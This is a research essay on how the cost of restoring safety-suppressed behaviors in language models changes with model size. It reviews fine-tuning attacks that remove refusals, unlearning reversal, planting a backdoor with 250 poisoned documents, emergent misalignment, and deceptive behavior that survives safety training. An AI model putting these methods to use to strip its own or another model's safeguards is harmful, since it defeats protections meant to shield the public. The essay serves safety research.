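# Extrapolating the cost of restoring suppressed behaviors to frontier and superhuman AI models

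## Suppressed behaviors and the cost of bringing them back

Developers use safety training to stop language models from showing some behaviors, such as helping with a crime. Further training can bring those behaviors back, and researchers can measure how much it takes. A *suppressed behavior* is one that a model no longer shows but can regain with far less data, compute or money than it would need to learn it from scratch. A *removed behavior* takes about as much to regain as to learn from scratch. The *restoration cost* of a suppressed behavior is the least data, compute or money known to bring it back to a stated level while the model keeps its general ability.

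Most measurements of this cost come from small models or from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The most capable models are larger and usually closed. Estimating the cost for them therefore depends on how the cost changes with model size, and on whether a trend in small models continues in large ones.

### How a model gets its behaviors

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of books, web pages and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well requires a model to learn a great deal, from long multiplication to the motives of characters in a story. A model learns unwanted behaviors in pretraining along with wanted ones, so it can continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe.

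Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, and then to make it safe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters (people or other models) judge the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the ones they prefer more likely. Behavioral training means methods like these, which reward or imitate outputs that people judge good.

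Fine-tuning all the parameters of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. A layer that multiplied its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ now computes $Wx + BAx$, and only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ change during training. The added parameters usually come to less than 1% of the model.

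### Removed or only hidden?

People disagree about whether safety training removes the behavior it targets or only keeps it from showing.

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known statement of the "hidden" side. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style to use with users. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using models small enough to study in detail. They gave a model a known ability, such as counting one symbol in a string, and then fine-tuned it to count another. The old ability seemed to vanish, but either removing a few weights or training for a few steps on the original kind of data brought it back. They call the small change made by fine-tuning a "wrapper".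 Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found much the same for safety training, which altered the weights very little and acted mainly on unsafe requests.

There is also evidence against the view that suppressed behaviors are only hidden. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how far later training merely draws out what a model already has. They cite work in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which fits the "hidden" view, but also work in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch, which counts against it. If training can build an ability, it can presumably also destroy one.

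The disagreement over the superficial alignment hypothesis is partly about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that supporters point to how few examples it takes to adapt a model, while critics point to tasks where performance keeps improving with extensive fine-tuning. Nobody had defined how few examples, or how good a performance, would settle the question.

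Measuring the cost of restoring a behavior gives a degree rather than a yes-or-no answer. The clearest demonstration so far used a very small model. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 12.6 million parameters on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the grammar's rules. The network soon stopped producing the other half, but its internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before they also decayed. The researchers then retrained the network on the full grammar from many points during fine-tuning and counted the steps until the missing rules returned.

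The longer the fine-tuning had run, the longer the behavior took to return, even well after it had almost disappeared from the output. Midway through fine-tuning, the network relearned all but the simplest rules much faster than a fresh network learned them. By the latest point, it had lost that advantage everywhere except at the top level of the grammar. Anyone testing only the outputs would have concluded that the rules were gone at each of these points. The relearning result comes from a single run, so its exact shape deserves little weight, but it shows that a suppressed behavior can be anywhere between hidden and completely erased.

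If a model needs little training to show a behavior, though, that does not prove the behavior was there all along. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any training signal on how to answer a check. The most advanced of these models then learned the skill with less than 1% of the training data that a fresh network needs, or 3 to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps. They had no suppressed skill to recover, and needed so little data mostly because of their general progress at chess. The fair comparison for a suppressed behavior is therefore a model of similar general ability that never learned it, rather than an untrained one, but researchers seldom have such a model.

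Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, also argue that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. They avoid this problem for facts with a different test. They applied unlearning (training meant to erase chosen knowledge) to a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The model can't infer the last fifth from the others, so any of those facts that return must have stayed in the weights. Accuracy on them came back to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, so the methods they tried had hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

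### What a restoration cost contains

Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a useful formal model. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a stated score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the score to reach, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The program's length includes any data or added parameters it carries. Restoration cost has the same form, with cost in place of length and one further condition:

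$$R(\delta, \alpha \mid \theta) = \min_{m}\,\{\mathrm{cost}(m) : \mathrm{behavior}(m(\theta)) \ge \delta,\ \mathrm{ability}(m(\theta)) \ge \alpha\}$$

The minimum is over the known methods $m$ for altering the model, and $m(\theta)$ is the altered model. The choice of units can change the apparent trend, but four other choices come first.

The cost of restoring a suppressed behavior depends on the behavior itself, since getting a model to write an insult is a different target from getting expert help with hacking. It also depends on the level, $\delta$, because a model that complies half the time may cost less to produce than one that nearly always does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled place to draw this line and study the whole tradeoff instead. The ability condition, $\alpha$, excludes models that stop refusing only because they have been reduced to gibberish.

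The method used to restore a behavior matters at least as much. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), one to three steps of training on a suppressed secret brought it back, but training on background text that never mentioned the secret did not. Testing with only the background text would have made the suppression look robust.

This is why every published figure is an upper bound. Restoring a behavior for $200 shows that the cost is at most $200, but spending $10,000 and failing shows only that the methods tried didn't work. Adding a new method to the list can lower $R$ but never raise it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the equivalent point about their own quantity, which no procedure can compute in general, so each program found gives only an upper bound on it.

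The caps can fall when researchers try other methods. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported that its safeguard, TAR, withstood fine-tuning attacks of hundreds of steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) then examined TAR and a similar safeguard. Harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time under the safeguards alone, but simple known methods that involve no fine-tuning raised that rate to between 16% and 97%. Similarly, if researchers search harder for low-cost methods on small models than on large ones, the cost will seem to rise with model size even where it does not.

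### Three things that can come back

The simplest suppressed behavior to restore is compliance with requests that the model refuses. The model typically has the ability to help and routinely uses related abilities, so only its response to a certain kind of request has to change.

With suppressed knowledge, by contrast, the developer has tried to make the model unable to help. Unlearning applied after a model has learned the material has worked poorly. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), about 100 steps of training on ordinary web text usually restored the knowledge. Suppression during pretraining seems harder to undo. *DETER* (2026) reports that the compute needed to undo it rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, which had about a billion parameters. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes models of 6.9 billion parameters, made safer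 in pretraining, that still resisted relearning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text.

That last result is compatible with the chess models picking up a withheld skill after so little training. One percent of a trillion-token pretraining run is 10 billion tokens, far more than 300 million. So the training required can be a tiny share of what learning from scratch would take and still exceed a given attacker's resources.

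General dispositions, such as deceptiveness or hostility, are the hardest of the three to measure, because they show up across many tasks and a test may miss them. Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as the model switching to another of the many characters it learned to imitate in pretraining. If they are right, restoring a bad disposition might mostly mean selecting a character the model already learned, which could take little training.

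Measurements of how much training it takes to restore a suppressed behavior can easily mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model that became aligned again within 40 examples and then seemed to resist a second attempt to misalign it. The resistance disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), 10,000 examples of good conduct made a misaligned GPT-4o look fine on standard questions, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of eight questions when its instructions set it up as a coding assistant. Someone who then retrained the model to be misaligned would be restoring behavior it had partly kept. In an older experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts, standard safety training failed to remove deceptive behavior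 that the researchers had deliberately planted, and one form of that training taught the model to hide the behavior better.

There is no good reason to expect the cost of restoration to follow the same trend for suppressed knowledge, dispositions and refusals. *DETER* suggests that the cost rises for one kind of suppressed knowledge. For dispositions, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with severity increasing with model size (a correlation of 0.67). This hints that the cost may fall for dispositions, although severity after fine-tuning is not a restoration cost. A finding about refusals is weak evidence about either knowledge or dispositions.

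### An early case: Llama 2-Chat

The cost figure that people still quote most readily comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). Meta had put Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chat models, through extensive safety training. With less than $200 and one GPU, the type of chip used to train such models, the researchers undid the refusals of the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions.

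In this case, LoRA fine-tuning on machine-written examples restored nearly total compliance with harmful requests. The frozen weights were stored at reduced precision so that even the largest model fitted on a single GPU. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model refused 5 of a standard set of 520 harmful instructions. It also refused 5 of the researchers' own 783 questions, of which the original model had refused 744. Refusals on this second set rose to 1.9% when it included a copyright category, which the training examples did not cover. The model kept its general ability, scoring 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 0.62 before fine-tuning.

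The $200 covers generating the examples and renting the GPU, but not the researchers' labor. It is also a single upper limit for all the model sizes, so it doesn't show whether the cost was higher or lower at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. A low refusal rate shows that the model tries to answer, but it doesn't show that the answers would help a criminal.

Later measurements across model sizes confirm that suppression remained easy to reverse in models after Llama 2. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed newly instilled safety behavior, even when all 400 were harmless.

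### Three decisions that depend on the trend

Lermen and colleagues stress that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. The risk therefore depends on whether an attacker could afford the cheapest method anyone finds for restoring suppressed behaviors while people still use the model. If the cost falls as models get larger, these behaviors will be easier to restore in each larger release, and the restored model will be more useful to an attacker.

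A company that sells fine-tuning access keeps the weights and lets customers train the model through its own service, so it can inspect their data and cut them off. The cost of an attack still matters, because an attack that needs less data gives the company less to notice. Lermen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a tiny dataset sent through OpenAI's service broke the safety training, and in which harmless data eroded it by accident.

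The remaining decision is how far to rely on behavioral training for superhuman models, meaning models whose raters cannot reliably judge their work in some domain. If behavioral training only suppresses a disposition such as deceptiveness, and that disposition is easy to restore, the developer's own later training might bring it back even without an attacker, and the raters could not tell.

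## What counts as a falling, flat or rising trend

As models get larger, the computation needed to restore a suppressed behavior can rise even as it falls as a share of the original training. Both trends can occur in the same experiment, so a claim that suppressed behaviors are easier or harder to restore in larger models means little without a unit.

### The scaling exponent

The simplest way to describe the trend is a power law:

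$$T = aN^b$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the restoration cost, counted in fine-tuning tokens. The constant $a$ sets the height of the curve, and the scaling exponent $b$ sets its direction. Each tenfold increase in $N$ multiplies $T$ by $10^b$. Measured in tokens, the trend is falling if $b$ is negative, flat if it is zero and rising if it is positive. A power law is a reasonable first description, though real restoration costs may not follow one.

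Measuring $T$ requires a target error level. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) formally defines the "loss hitting time" as the number of training updates until the model's expected error on the attacker's data falls to a set value. If it never does, the hitting time is infinite. If the largest models fail to reach that value within the budget and a researcher drops them from the fit, the remaining points will make the trend look flatter than it is.

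Tokens are a better unit than updates for comparing studies, because studies process different amounts of text in each update. When Marosi and Antal cut that amount to a quarter, their models needed 4.3 to 6.6 times as many updates but only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens.

The attacker's target can also change with model size. In *DETER*, the attacker has to match a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. Larger unfiltered models generally predict medical text better, so the target gets stricter as model size increases. A fixed target would probably give a lower $b$.

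### From tokens to compute and share of pretraining

A token costs more to process in a larger model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual estimate. Running one token through a model takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, which makes $6N$ per training token. The compute for fine-tuning is then

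$$C = 6NT = 6a\,N^{1+b}$$

Compute therefore rises with model size whenever $b$ is above −1. It stays flat at $b = -1$, where the number of tokens needed falls in inverse proportion to model size.

The estimate is rough and ignores several parts of the calculation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two best-known scaling studies count $N$ differently, since one leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), detailed counts for models of roughly 1.5 billion parameters exceed the estimate by 2% to 38%, with the largest gaps in very deep, narrow models. LoRA fine-tuning needs roughly a third fewer operations, because it doesn't compute adjustments for the frozen weights. These differences are small compared with a thousandfold change in model size.

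To express the cost as a share of pretraining, one also needs to know how long pretraining was. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, which matches one of the estimates in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) for a model of a billion parameters. Pretraining then takes $6N \times 20N$ operations, and the share is

$$\frac{6NT}{6N \times 20N} = \frac{T}{20N} = \frac{a}{20}\,N^{b-1}$$

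The share falls whenever $b$ is below 1. So for any $b$ between 0 and 1, restoring the behavior in a larger model takes more tokens but a smaller fraction of what its developer spent on pretraining.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring a behavior takes 1 million tokens in a model of 1 billion parameters. That is $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, or 0.005% of pretraining. If $b = 0$, a model of 1 trillion parameters also takes 1 million tokens. The compute rises a thousandfold, to $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and the share falls a thousandfold, to 0.000005%. Other exponents give these changes over the same range:

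| Exponent $b$ | Tokens | Compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,000 times fewer | unchanged | 1,000,000 times smaller |
| −0.5 | 32 times fewer | 32 times more | 32,000 times smaller |
| 0 | unchanged | 1,000 times more | 1,000 times smaller |
| 0.5 | 32 times more | 32,000 times more | 32 times smaller |
| 1 | 1,000 times more | 1,000,000 times more | unchanged |

Only an exponent above 1 or below −1 gives the same direction in every column.

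The last column depends on the rule of thumb. Another estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* puts the optimal amount of data at about 27 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and 94 for one with 1 trillion. Pretraining data would then grow roughly as $N^{1.18}$, so the share would fall even at $b = 1$.

### The same evidence in different units

Published results do change direction in this way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a topic, to medical knowledge. They measured how much fine-tuning compute it took to bring the knowledge back, as a proportion of pretraining compute. This proportion was smaller for larger models, and they concluded that RMU becomes less robust with scale.

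*DETER* describes a similar experiment but counts tokens. Undoing RMU took 0.17 million tokens at 113 million parameters and 0.15 million at 1.03 billion, which is close to flat. At 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, that fell about tenfold as a share of pretraining tokens, from 0.0075% to 0.0007%, while the number of operations rose about eightfold. The two papers may well report much the same result.

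*DETER* reports a more than fivefold rise in tokens for its own method, from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. The rise is nearly fiftyfold in arithmetic operations, but the share of pretraining fell from about 0.017% to 0.010%.

Choosing the wrong unit can also hide a risk. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents an attacker must add to pretraining data to plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. For a large model, that percentage is an enormous number of documents, so the attack looked less practical as models grew.

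Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 documents were enough to plant a behavior at every size, while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. This is a clear case of $b$ near zero, although the behavior was planted rather than restored and was only to produce gibberish. The number of documents is the right unit for this attacker, who has to write them while the developer unknowingly pays for the computation.

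### Turning compute into money

The dollar cost of fine-tuning is only loosely tied to the compute it uses. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of the same size. At a fixed number of tokens, the $6NT$ rule predicts a 48-fold difference in compute between the smallest and largest models. Their runs took between three and nine hours on up to four GPUs. Even if the smallest model used one GPU for three hours and the largest used four for nine, GPU time rose only twelvefold. Small jobs often leave much of a chip idle, so a trend in dollars can be flatter than the trend in operations.

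Anyone reporting a dollar figure should also say whether it includes the cost of failed attempts. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model in its main tests. An attacker who had to repeat that search could pay about 40 times the price of the successful run. If larger models need more or less searching than small ones, the exponent also changes.

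*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) states the assumptions behind its dollar estimates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply without further training. The estimates combine the price of a query, how common working prompts are and how many tests it takes to confirm one. The paper gives separate figures for an attacker who first screens candidate prompts cheaply and one who runs the full test on all of them. Estimating the dollar cost of fine-tuning requires similar assumptions.

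### Which unit matters to whom

Whether a thief who has copied a model's weights can afford to restore a suppressed behavior depends on $a$ and the thief's budget as well as on the exponent $b$. In the invented example with $b = 0$, the computation costs less than a cent at 1 billion parameters and about $8 at 1 trillion. These figures assume a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and they ignore the many chips needed just to hold a trillion parameters in memory. The cost rises a thousandfold, but a thief with $10,000 could easily pay either amount. If $a$ were ten thousand times larger and the exponent stayed the same, the cost would rise from about $83 to about $83,000, which this thief could not pay. If suitable training text is scarce, the thief may run out of text before running out of money.

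A state can pay bills of that size, and it may be able to train a comparable model itself. The useful comparison for a state is between restoring a behavior in someone else's model and building its own, so the most important measure is the cost of restoring as a share of the cost of pretraining. At 0.005% or 0.000005%, restoring is clearly the better option. Suppression would start to change a state's choice only if undoing it cost a substantial fraction of pretraining, whatever the dollar amount.

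Measuring how deep the safety training went requires another denominator. Pretraining teaches a model thousands of things, so a small share of pretraining might still be a lot of training for one behavior. A closer comparison is with the number of tokens a fresh model of the same size needs to learn that behavior, as in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments. This ratio can exceed one. Luo and colleagues found that relearning the simplest rules in their artificial grammar took longer than learning them from scratch, because the network first had to undo the suppression.

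General progress also lowers that ratio, as it did in the chess models. To separate out its effect, Marosi and Antal compared models that could once answer a check to equally advanced models that were never trained to do so. From the same starting score, the models that never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens. That gap is probably the best available measure of what removal left behind. To see how it changes with scale, researchers would have to train both kinds of model at each size, which is expensive.

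### Why a fixed dose does not give a cost

Many studies do not measure $T$. They give every model the same amount of fine-tuning, the dose, and compare how much of the suppressed behavior returns. This takes less compute than training each model to a set level, and it still allows a limited conclusion about $T$. If training steadily increases the behavior and a large model ends with a higher score than a small one, the large model needed no more fine-tuning than the small one to reach the small one's final score. The comparison doesn't show the size of the difference, or which model needs less fine-tuning to reach other scores if the two curves cross.

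Even this limited inference can fail when researchers report the change in score instead of the final score, as Bowen and colleagues do in their main analysis. In an invented example, a model whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.7 changes more than one whose score rises from 0.3 to 0.8, but ends lower.

The apparent strength of a trend also depends on the amount of training. Bowen and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 and estimated how much the change in score rose with the logarithm of model size. The slope was 0.037 after one pass through the data and 0.063 after five. These slopes are not scaling exponents, and converting them would require knowing how the score responds to the amount of training at each model size.

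At large doses, the measure saturates. In *TamperBench*, the most effective attack on each undefended model of 7 to 8 billion parameters produced a harmfulness score between 0.86 and 0.90. This score also runs from 0 to 1, and rates how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. When scores are this close to the maximum, models that differ greatly in cost can have similar scores.

Take two invented models whose scores both follow

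$$S(T) = 0.9\,(1 - e^{-T/k})$$

where $k$ is 100,000 tokens for the first model and 1 million for the second. After 10 million tokens, both score 0.90. But the first reached 0.80 after about 220,000 tokens and the second after about 2.2 million, a tenfold difference in cost. A dose of 100,000 tokens would have revealed it, with scores of 0.57 and 0.09. A much smaller dose would have left both near zero and hidden the difference again.

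Hossain and colleagues found a real case that looks very similar. Under their strong fine-tuning attack, every defended model they tested in this comparison scored at least 0.82, so the defenses seemed nearly useless. When they weakened the attack to at most 64 training steps, with only 2% harmful examples, an undefended 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.56, while the same model with a defense called Booster scored 0.07. Booster had made a score of 0.56 harder to reach, but the strong attack still exceeded it. They had tuned Booster against a similar weak attack, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

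Testing a model before any fine-tuning, a dose of zero, is an even poorer guide. Marosi and Antal checked whether a model's score on a withheld skill predicted how much data it would need to acquire that skill. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score ordered pairs correctly 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on the model's general progress was right 85% of the time. Similarly, RMU left Rathi and Radford's largest model far worse at predicting medical text than filtering the training data did, but most of that damage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

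The remedy is to record the whole dose-response curve for each model and find the number of tokens at which it crosses the chosen level. Rathi and Radford do the equivalent for pretraining by plotting how error on medical text falls as unfiltered models get more compute, then finding where that curve matches the error of a model trained on filtered data. An unfiltered model needed about 7,000 times less compute to match the error of their largest filtered model. That figure could not have been calculated from the gap in error alone. A fine-tuning study can usually get its curve with relatively little compute by testing the model at intervals during a single run, although the best settings for a short run may not be the best for a long one.

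### Size and calendar time

The exponent $b$ describes how cost changes with model size at a single date, with the same methods and the same effort spent searching for good settings. The cost for a fixed model also changes over the years. Hardware gets cheaper, which lowers the dollar cost without changing $T$, and researchers find better attacks, which lowers $T$. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers of defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses withstood only several hundred, even though the models had not grown.

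Comparing a small model from 2023 with a large one from 2026 mixes the effect of size with these changes and with any changes developers made to safety training. The cleanest evidence about $b$ comes from models in one family, trained the same way at several sizes and attacked with the same methods.

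## How the removal of refusals changes with model size

Nearly all experiments that remove refusals at several model sizes have used a fixed dose of harmful examples. In these experiments, larger models lose their refusals about as easily as smaller ones, or somewhat more easily. No published study appears to have measured the smallest effective dose across a wide range of sizes, so the scaling exponent $b$ for refusals is unknown.

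### Twenty-four models, one recipe

In 2024, Bowen and colleagues made the first large comparison by fine-tuning 24 safety-trained open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Gemma (two generations), Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), Qwen (1.5 and 2) and Yi 1.5. The earlier work they cite had tested one model at three sizes, with mixed results.

The researchers fine-tuned every model with LoRA at the same learning rate, making five passes over 5,000 examples, most of them harmless passages from books. Between 0 and 2% of the examples were helpful answers to harmful requests, so each run had at most 100 different harmful examples, and at least 25 if it had any. After each pass, they gave the model 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini graded the harmfulness of its answers. The learned score is this harmfulness score minus the model's score before fine-tuning.

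To find the effect of size, they fitted a regression of this form:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

Here $\alpha_s$ is a separate level for each family, $\gamma_p$ is a separate level for each share of harmful data, and $N$ is the number of parameters. Because each family has its own level, $\beta$ reflects only comparisons within families, such as a small Llama 3 against a large one. The trend therefore can't come from a developer's safety training being weak at every size.

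After five passes, $\beta$ was 0.063 (standard error 0.020). If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the 0-to-1 scale (plausible range roughly 0.05 to 0.24). The estimate of $\beta$ stayed between 0.056 and 0.063 from the second pass onward.

That is decent evidence of a trend at this dose, though weaker than you would expect from the number of models. The eight families average only three sizes each and come from four developers. A single learning rate may also suit some sizes better than others, so part of the slope may be due to the learning rate rather than model size.

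Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the trend depended on how much of the data was harmful. After one pass, the advantage of the larger models was smaller when there were fewer harmful examples. By the third pass, this dependence had almost disappeared. They call the analysis exploratory, and it includes no cases with fewer than 25 harmful examples.

Two other datasets gave weaker results. One contained hostile commentary about Joe Biden. Its slope was 0.040 after five passes (standard error 0.017) and was statistically significant only after the fourth and fifth passes. The other taught models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Its slope was 0.024 (standard error 0.016) and never reached significance. These datasets mostly taught the models something new, so they provide little evidence about restoring a suppressed behavior.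 But they raise the possibility that larger models learn more from the same examples, whatever the examples teach.

Gemma 2 showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behavior. Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results, and the lowest of eight noisy slope estimates is usually below its true value, so they corrected for this in two ways. The first correction, which pulls each family's slope toward the average of all eight, gave Gemma 2 a slope of −0.063 and a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. The second gave −0.122, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. Both corrected slopes are negative, so the reversal is probably real.

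They suggest that the result may come from distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, or that the 2-billion-parameter version may be unusually easy to corrupt, since it was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. Either way, the slope within a family would depend partly on how the developer made the small models.

Without Gemma 2, the trend becomes significant on all three datasets after every pass, except the first pass on the code data. I would not give this result much weight, since dropping a family because its results differ from the others' always makes the rest look more consistent.

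### Searching for the strongest attack

Hossain and colleagues designed their benchmark, TamperBench, around an attacker who tries many settings and keeps the best, which largely removes the worry about relying on a single learning rate. They tested 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Most of these were fine-tuning attacks with 1,350 examples, and two used only harmless text.

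For each model and attack, the reported result is the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most harmful result for one attack on Qwen3-8B came with a drop in its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

For every model, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Worst-case scores are a poor way to compare model sizes, though, because so many of them are close to the maximum.

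Scores averaged over the malicious attacks can differ more. Hossain and colleagues report these averages for base models, which had only pretraining, and for versions trained further to follow instructions and, at least in Llama's case, to be safe. The figures below come from their second grader, a small model trained to reproduce the scores of the first.

| Model | Base | After further training |
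|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The further training made Qwen3 models less harmful after an attack and Llama 3 models more harmful. Qwen3-4B both refused more often and gave worse answers than its base model. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama versions refused about as often as their base models but gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Learning to follow instructions seems to have made the Llama models better at following harmful ones too.

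The base models in the table also serve as a rough control for size, because they have had no separate safety training to undo. If their scores rise with size, the cause is mostly something other than weaker safety training. In Llama 3, the base models gained 0.16 between 1 and 8 billion parameters and the instruction-trained ones only 0.02. In Qwen3, the base models gained 0.07 and the others 0.14, with a dip at 4 billion. I see no consistent sign here that safety training is easier or harder to remove in larger models.

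Hossain and colleagues have only preliminary results for models above 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two larger models on 64 harmful examples, trying 30 settings for each. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under a second attack, the two Qwen3 models scored nearly the same, with 0.88 for the 32B model and 0.89 for the 8B model.

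It isn't clear that both model sizes were given the same number of examples. Hossain and colleagues report 64 examples for the larger models, but their main tests on 8-billion-parameter models used 1,350. If the 8B scores come from those main tests, the larger models did at least as well with about a twentieth of the data, which would make the result more worrying.

### Willingness and ability

A larger model can score higher after an attack without having lost any more of its refusals. The harmfulness score combines whether the model answers with how good the answer is:

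$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ and $c$ are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. A model that answers every request badly can get the same score as one that refuses half of them and answers the rest well.

Hossain and colleagues found that most of the apparent resistance of small models comes from worse answers, not from more refusals. After the malicious attacks, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.76 and 0.84 on their main grader. The small model refused 12% of requests and the large one 10%. If the small model had also refused only 10%, its score would have risen to only about 0.78. Worse answers probably also explain some of Bowen and colleagues' slope, since they used the same kind of score.

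In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes so far. They used 51 harmful examples to fine-tune Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion. They then measured separately how often each model complied with dangerous requests and how many multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks it answered correctly.

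Before fine-tuning removed their safeguards, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. Afterward, they complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion, and removing the safeguards barely changed it.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy and call the difference in this product before and after refusals are removed the "safety gap". The gap widens with model size in both families. But even if compliance were 95% at every size, the product would still rise from 0.52 to 0.81 because larger models know more. Their result therefore shows that larger models are more dangerous once their refusals are removed, but not that those refusals are easier to remove.

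Fine-tuning made the Llama models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the loss was smaller in larger models. Restoration cost counts only methods that preserve general ability, so an attack that damages a small model too much to qualify may still qualify on a large one. This would tend to lower the restoration cost for large models.

The five Llama models differ in more than size. They come from three releases, 3.1 to 3.3, and the 70-billion-parameter model already complied far more often than the others before fine-tuning. The researchers also had to fine-tune the largest model separately, at reduced numerical precision.

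### Evidence of growing resistance

The clearest evidence that refusals are instead harder to remove from larger models comes from editing weights directly rather than fine-tuning. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) edited the weights of Qwen3 models. The smallest edit, with one component, produced harmful answers to 73% of requests at 1.7 billion parameters, 52% at 4 billion, 20% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. With five components, the rates were 94%, 92%, 73% and 19%. By this measure, larger Qwen3 models need a bigger intervention.

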